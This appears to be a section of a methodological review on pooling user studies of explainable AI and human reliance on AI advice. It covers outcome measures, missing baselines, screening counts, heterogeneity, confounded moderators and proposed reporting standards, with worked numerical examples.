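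To reach consensus, Raees and Papangelis suggest bringing the three views into common frameworks, chosen according to what the AI is for. One candidate framework focuses on cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is correct, but not both. That would work well for testing whether people can tell good advice from bad, but it would exclude concurrent studies and mistakes that the person and the AI share. *A Survey of AI Reliance* instead recommends fitting the measure to the task, using switch rates or weight of advice where there is a right answer, and clicks or delegation where the decision is a matter of taste. It also recommends reporting how accurate people are without help.

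Researchers may find it easier to agree on what to publish than on a definition of reliance. If they published the number of cases in each of the eight sequences, readers could calculate every measure in this section for two-answer tasks, except those that use confidence. Researchers who use a concurrent protocol could publish four counts, one for each combination of right or wrong advice and right or wrong final answer, and add a group that gets no advice. For tasks with more than two options, they would also need to record whether each answer matched the AI's.

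Totals still don't show how reliance changes over time. Someone who starts out ignoring the AI and ends up accepting all its advice can have the same average as someone who does the opposite, but the two would behave very differently after a month at work. Publishing each person's decisions in order would solve this. It wouldn't help much with chatbots, because their answers may be partly right and people can accept only part of an answer. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as following the advice.

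## Which design gaps prevent studies from being pooled

Besides measuring reliance in different ways, user studies have other design gaps that make them hard to combine. When Haag tried to estimate whether explanations improve people's decisions, he found 336 papers with user studies of suitable kinds of explanation but could use only 27. Most of the others either had no group that worked without explanations or didn't score decisions as right or wrong.

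### What a meta-analysis needs from each study

A meta-analyst can pool a study, or average its result with those of others, only if its authors supply three things:

- The same contrast as in the other studies, such as AI advice with an explanation against the same advice without one.
- A comparable outcome, such as the share of correct decisions.
- The average in each group, with its spread and the number of people, or the raw data needed to calculate them.

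The meta-analyst also needs to know each study's moderators, which are features that may change the size or direction of an effect, such as participants' expertise or the AI's accuracy. Without this information, the meta-analyst can still average the results but can't tell why they differ.

Here are three invented studies of loan decisions.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Advice only; advice with feature attribution | Advice only; advice with feature attribution | Advice with feature attribution; advice with counterfactuals |
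| People per group | 50 | 64 | 50 |
| Correct decisions | 70%; 74% | 75%; 78% | 76%; 79% |
| Spread | Standard deviation 10 points | Standard error 1.5 points | Standard deviation 10 points |
| AI accuracy | 80% | Not reported | 80% |

Study 1 gives a standardised difference of 4/10 = 0.40. Study 2 reports a standard error of 1.5. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so the standard deviation is 1.5 × √64 = 12 and the standardised difference is 3/12 = 0.25. Weighting the two differences by group size gives (50 × 0.40 + 64 × 0.25) / 114, or about 0.32.

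Reviewers can't pool Study 3 with the others because its difference of 0.30, though similar in size, measures the advantage of one explanation over another. They can include Study 2 in the average but not in an analysis of whether AI accuracy matters. If Study 2 had also left out the standard error, they couldn't include it in the average either, because a gain of 3 points is 0.6 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 5 points but only 0.1 if it is 30.

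The spread of scores also depends on how many cases each person judges. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments on people working with AI, some of which used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500. Suppose that people's true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 15 cases each, chance widens the standard deviation of their scores to about 14 points, so an explanation that adds 4 points has a standardised effect of 0.29. With 500 cases, the standard deviation stays close to 8 points and the same explanation has an effect of 0.49. Two studies can therefore have different standardised effects even when the explanation improved accuracy equally in both.

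Within-subjects studies have a similar problem because their effect sizes can be calculated with either of two standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in each condition and a correlation of 0.8 between conditions, the standard deviation of people's individual gains is 6.3 points. An average gain of 4 points is then an effect size of 0.40 when divided by the first standard deviation and 0.63 when divided by the second. Converting between them requires the correlation or each person's scores.

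### Comparing one explanation with another

If people make 75% of loan decisions correctly with either feature attribution or counterfactuals, the two explanations could be equally helpful, useless or harmful, depending on whether people would have scored 65%, 75% or 85% without any explanation. Even if people scored higher with one explanation than the other, it might only be the less harmful of the two.

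*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared two kinds of help but had no group without help, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none. One group used a chatbot based on a large language model, and the other got static questions and answers. The groups did about equally well at understanding the model being explained (0.50 and 0.47), spotting its errors (0.34 and 0.31) and making accurate predictions. The paper concludes that conversation brought no measurable improvement over static information, which is a fair reading for a small experiment.

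*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared two types of explanation with a baseline that had no explanation. Participants gave written reports an average of 3.70 for understandability and a chatbot 3.67, both significantly higher than the baseline's 3.24. Without the baseline, the study could have compared the two explanations but not shown that either was rated higher than no explanation. These ratings couldn't go into a meta-analysis of decision accuracy, but the same design would work for accuracy.

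Pičulin and colleagues audited 607 papers and found that most user studies lack a baseline or placebo explanations. They also found unrealistic settings and reported that most studies are not reproducible and do not discuss their limitations.

A missing baseline keeps a study out of the pooled average. Studies in unrealistic settings can still be pooled, and fifty experiments with crowd workers could give a very precise estimate, but only for crowd workers. Poor reproducibility makes it harder to repeat a study with the missing baseline group added.

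The best choice of baseline depends on the question. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people with no AI, people with AI predictions, and people with both predictions and explanations. This design separates the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit.

Comparing an explanation with a placebo tests only whether the information in the explanation matters. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the LIME highlights produced a 10-point gain over no explanation but only a 3-point gain over a placebo. A meta-analyst should therefore average the two kinds of comparison separately. The pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues included both kinds of comparison group, so its results could go into either analysis.

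*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) looks for a better baseline than no explanation for judging future methods. A stronger baseline makes sense for someone developing a new method, because doing better than no explanation may be easy. But if researchers used it in place of a no-explanation group, rather than alongside one, their studies could no longer show whether explaining helps.

Meta-analysts can sometimes include a study like Study 3 by using network meta-analysis, which links studies through a shared condition. Feature attribution was 0.32 above no explanation in Studies 1 and 2, and counterfactuals were 0.30 above feature attribution in Study 3. Adding these gives an estimate of 0.62 for counterfactuals against no explanation. But this works only if the studies are alike in everything else that affects the result. If the participants in Study 3 were experts and those in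 Studies 1 and 2 were crowd workers, the estimate might not hold for either group.

### How many studies survive the screening

Haag searched three databases and followed references and citations. He then assessed 444 papers in all, and set aside 81 on other kinds of explanation and 27 without a user study. This is what happened to the remaining 336:

| Outcome of screening | Papers |
|---|---|
| Didn't measure people's performance on a task | 101 |
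| No control group, either unaided or with AI advice only | 82 |
| Unsuitable design: people worked under several conditions | 47 |
| No objective right-or-wrong measure of decisions | 37 |
| No explanation during the task itself | 19 |
| Participants had to predict the AI's output | 15 |
| No standard deviation available, even after an email to the authors | 8 |
| Included | 27 |

Haag excluded 138 papers because of their outcomes and another 82 because they had no control group. The table lists each paper under only one reason, so it undercounts the problems that Haag checked for later. For example, some of the 82 papers without a control group may also have lacked standard deviations.

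Some of these papers have no design flaw. A study of whether people can predict an AI's output may be sound, and it belongs in a meta-analysis of understanding. The 47 papers with unsuitable designs are a more debatable case. Haag excluded them because of carryover between conditions, but Vaccaro and colleagues kept such studies, which supplied 198 of their 370 effect sizes. Excluding them makes the remaining studies more alike, but it probably also removes many experiments with professionals, which often use this design.

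Even the included studies don't all make the same comparison. In some, the control group saw only the AI's prediction, while in others it also saw a confidence score. If a confidence score already helps people decide when to follow the AI, an explanation has less to add. Haag treated the two kinds of control group as one condition to have enough data.

The earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had only nine usable papers. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a later review, reports 44 studies in those nine papers, whereas Haag counts 33 studies in 27 papers. Schemmer and colleagues were probably counting something closer to individual comparisons, so the number of papers is a better guide to how much the evidence has grown.

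Vaccaro and colleagues studied people working with AI more broadly, with or without explanations. They required each paper to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together, along with enough information to calculate the spread. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, with 106 experiments in total. The search looked for common words such as "human", "AI", "assist" and "experiment" in abstracts, so many of the results must have been about something else. The low number that qualified therefore doesn't show that the other 99% were badly designed.

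To include studies with missing numbers, the reviewers calculated standard deviations from confidence intervals or published data, wrote to authors, and measured values off graphs when nobody replied. Leaving out the effect sizes they had estimated barely changed the averages. Missing standard deviations are therefore a smaller problem than they seem, as long as the authors published a graph or the data.

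Missing results for the AI alone are harder to recover, and automating the review doesn't help if nobody measured them. For a newer meta-analysis limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, dropped the requirement that studies report these results. They used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The agents found 15,495 records, passed 2,403 on title and abstract, and included 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. Only 171 of those effect sizes (9%) came with a result for the AI alone.

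In most user studies of explanations, researchers could report the AI's solo performance without recruiting anyone. When the AI recommends one of two answers, that performance is its accuracy on the cases participants saw.

### How much the results vary

Meta-analysts often describe disagreement between studies with I², the estimated share of the variation in results that goes beyond chance differences in who took part. The usual formula is

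I² = (Q − df) / Q

where Q adds up the squared distances of the results from their average, giving precise results more weight, and df is the number of results minus one. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would be close to df.

Haag had 68 comparisons of advice with and without explanations, which gives 67 degrees of freedom, and Q was 133.48. I² was therefore (133.48 − 67)/133.48, or 50%. For comparisons between people with explained advice and people with no help, I² was 86%. The higher figure is unsurprising because these comparisons also reflect the quality of the AI's advice, which varies between studies. Much of that variation cancels out when both groups get the same advice.

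Much of the remaining disagreement came from a few results. Removing the five most unusual comparisons cut I² from 50% to 15%. But among comparisons with unaided people, removing the three most unusual only reduced I² from 86% to 84%.

Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 93.8% for comparisons with people alone and 97.7% for comparisons with the better of the person or the AI alone. I² also rises with study size, so these percentages don't show how far apart the results are. For comparisons with people alone, the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.63 around an average of 0.64. If these effects were normally distributed, AI help would make people worse in about one in six experimental comparisons, even though the average effect is clearly positive.

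*How explainable AI affects human performance* concludes that the results of heatmap studies depended heavily on what the researchers compared and on how accurate the AI was.

### When variety helps and when it doesn't

Varied studies can show where explanations help, as long as researchers report how their studies differed. If every team had tested LIME highlights on beer reviews with an AI that was 84% accurate, the average would be precise, but nobody would know whether it held for loan decisions or a less accurate AI.

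Vaccaro and colleagues found that the AI did better than people alone in 249 of their effect sizes, and people did better than the AI in 121. Combining the two tended to beat either alone when people were better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They could find this pattern because the tasks varied and they included only papers that reported how well people and the AI each did alone.

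Haag could compare types of explanation, because papers report them, and found no significant difference. He couldn't test whether AI accuracy and several other factors moderate the effect of explanations, because most papers didn't report them or the studies were too similar. This is a serious gap because AI accuracy can reverse the apparent effect of an explanation.

Reporting is not enough if the moderators vary together. Suppose that six studies fall into two groups:

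| | AI accuracy 65% | AI accuracy 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Lay participants | No studies | Three studies, average effect 0.3 |
| Professionals | Three studies, average effect 0 | No studies |

The difference could come from the participants, the AI or both. Ten more studies of the same two combinations of participants and AI would make the two averages more precise but wouldn't help explain the difference. One study of lay participants with the less accurate AI would be more useful. An effect near 0.3 would suggest that the participants matter, and an effect near 0 that the AI's accuracy does.

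Studies that use the same type of data often share other design choices too. Experiments on text often use crowd workers and reviews that anyone can read, while experiments on medical scans tend to use doctors and deep networks. Schemmer and colleagues found that explainable AI was more effective with text than with tables of data. Their comparison drew on only nine papers, so the difference could come from the type of data or from the tasks, participants or AI models that happened to go with it.

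The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues disagree about explanations, probably for a similar reason. In the 2024 analysis, it made no significant difference whether the AI gave an explanation. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), people gained more from AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002). Both analyses compared assisted people with unaided people, then grouped the results by whether the AI gave an explanation. The studies with explanations may also have had better AI, easier tasks or different participants. *AutoAnalysis* warns that its moderators overlap and that analysing them one at a time can't separate their effects.

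Comparing people with and without explanations within the same experiment avoids this problem, because the task, participants and AI stay the same. Haag pooled such comparisons, so his estimate is better evidence about explanations than either of the others, though it draws on far fewer papers than *AutoAnalysis*. But the problem returns when he asks whether one type of explanation works better than another, because he then compares different studies.

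### A minimum reporting table

Researchers could fix some of these gaps by publishing one short table with every study. It might look like this for an experiment with 120 loan officers:

| What to report | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| What each group saw | Advice and confidence score; the same plus feature attribution | Matching the contrast |
| People per group and their expertise | 60 and 60 loan officers | Weighting the study; comparing experts with lay participants |
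| Cases per person and AI accuracy on them | 40 cases, AI right on 32 | Comparing studies by AI accuracy; judging how noisy the scores are |
| Average score and standard deviation | 74% (9 points); 77% (10 points) | Calculating the effect |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 85%; 90% | Estimating the result for a better or worse AI |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30%; 25% | The same |

A within-subjects study would also need the correlation between people's scores in the different conditions. Researchers already have most of this information, so the table would take perhaps an hour to make. It would also help supply the basic facts about participants that many papers leave out.

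Such a table would do more to explain differences between results than to increase the number of usable studies. Haag excluded only eight papers for lacking a standard deviation. Better reporting might have allowed some of the 37 papers without a right-or-wrong measure to be included, if the researchers had collected suitable data, but it couldn't have made up for the missing control group in 82 others.

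With 120 participants, a team comparing two explanations can have 60 people in each group, or 40 if it adds a group that sees no explanation. The smaller groups make the uncertainty about each difference between groups about 22% larger. Adding the group still seems worthwhile for most studies, because without it the team can't tell whether either explanation was better than none.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose benchmark tasks, agreed performance measures, a classification of the ways people and AI work together, and a public database of experiments. The database would hold raw data, code, the AI's outputs and logs of what participants did. Raw data would be especially valuable because meta-analysts could use it to calculate results that the original paper left out, including measures of reliance devised after the study was run.

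### Shared software and shared protocols

Vaccaro and colleagues note that researchers mostly used their own experimental platforms and materials, which adds variation unrelated to the explanations. One team might put the AI's advice above the case in large type, and another might hide it behind a button. Shared software such as WebXAII, which Leguy and colleagues built to host these experiments, could remove some of the differences. If a team published its screens and stored predictions, another team could run the same experiment with different participants, or remove the explanations to create the missing control group.

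However, shared software won't make researchers measure the same outcome or recruit a control group. WebXAII displays stored text and images, so it suits studies that use loan files or X-rays, but not studies of a chatbot that responds to each person's questions. It also couldn't reproduce a doctor's working day. Shared software would therefore be most useful for the kind of experiment that is already most common.

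Running one protocol on several tasks is a more direct way to find out why results differ. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design, screens, pool of participants and AI accuracy for three tasks. These are the results for two of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
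| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone, and on birds they did better than either people or the AI alone. Differences in the screens, the participant pool or the AI's accuracy can't explain this. But people were much better at recognising birds than at spotting fake reviews, so the experiment can't show whether the subject matters or only how good people are at it. A third task that uses text but is easy for people would help separate the two.

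To separate several moderators, teams could agree in advance who tests what. Suppose that they want to study two tasks, two kinds of participant and two levels of AI accuracy. There are eight combinations, but four are enough for a first look:

| Task | Participants | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Lay | 85% |
| Loans | Professionals | 65% |
| X-rays | Lay | 65% |
| X-rays | Professionals | 85% |

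Each team would run its combination with and without explanations and calculate how much the explanations helped. To see whether AI accuracy matters, you compare the average benefit in the two 85% rows with the average in the two 65% rows. Each pair has one loan study and one X-ray study, and one group of lay participants and one of professionals, so those differences balance out. You can test whether the task or the type of participant matters in the same way.

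This shortcut assumes that the moderators don't affect one another, which may be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that such interactions exist, but they had too few studies to detect them. If explanations added 8 points for professionals reading X-rays with the more accurate AI, and nothing in any other combination, then in the four-row plan the task, the participants and the AI accuracy would each appear to increase the benefit by 4 points. The teams would have to test all eight combinations to find the real pattern, and half of those would require professionals.
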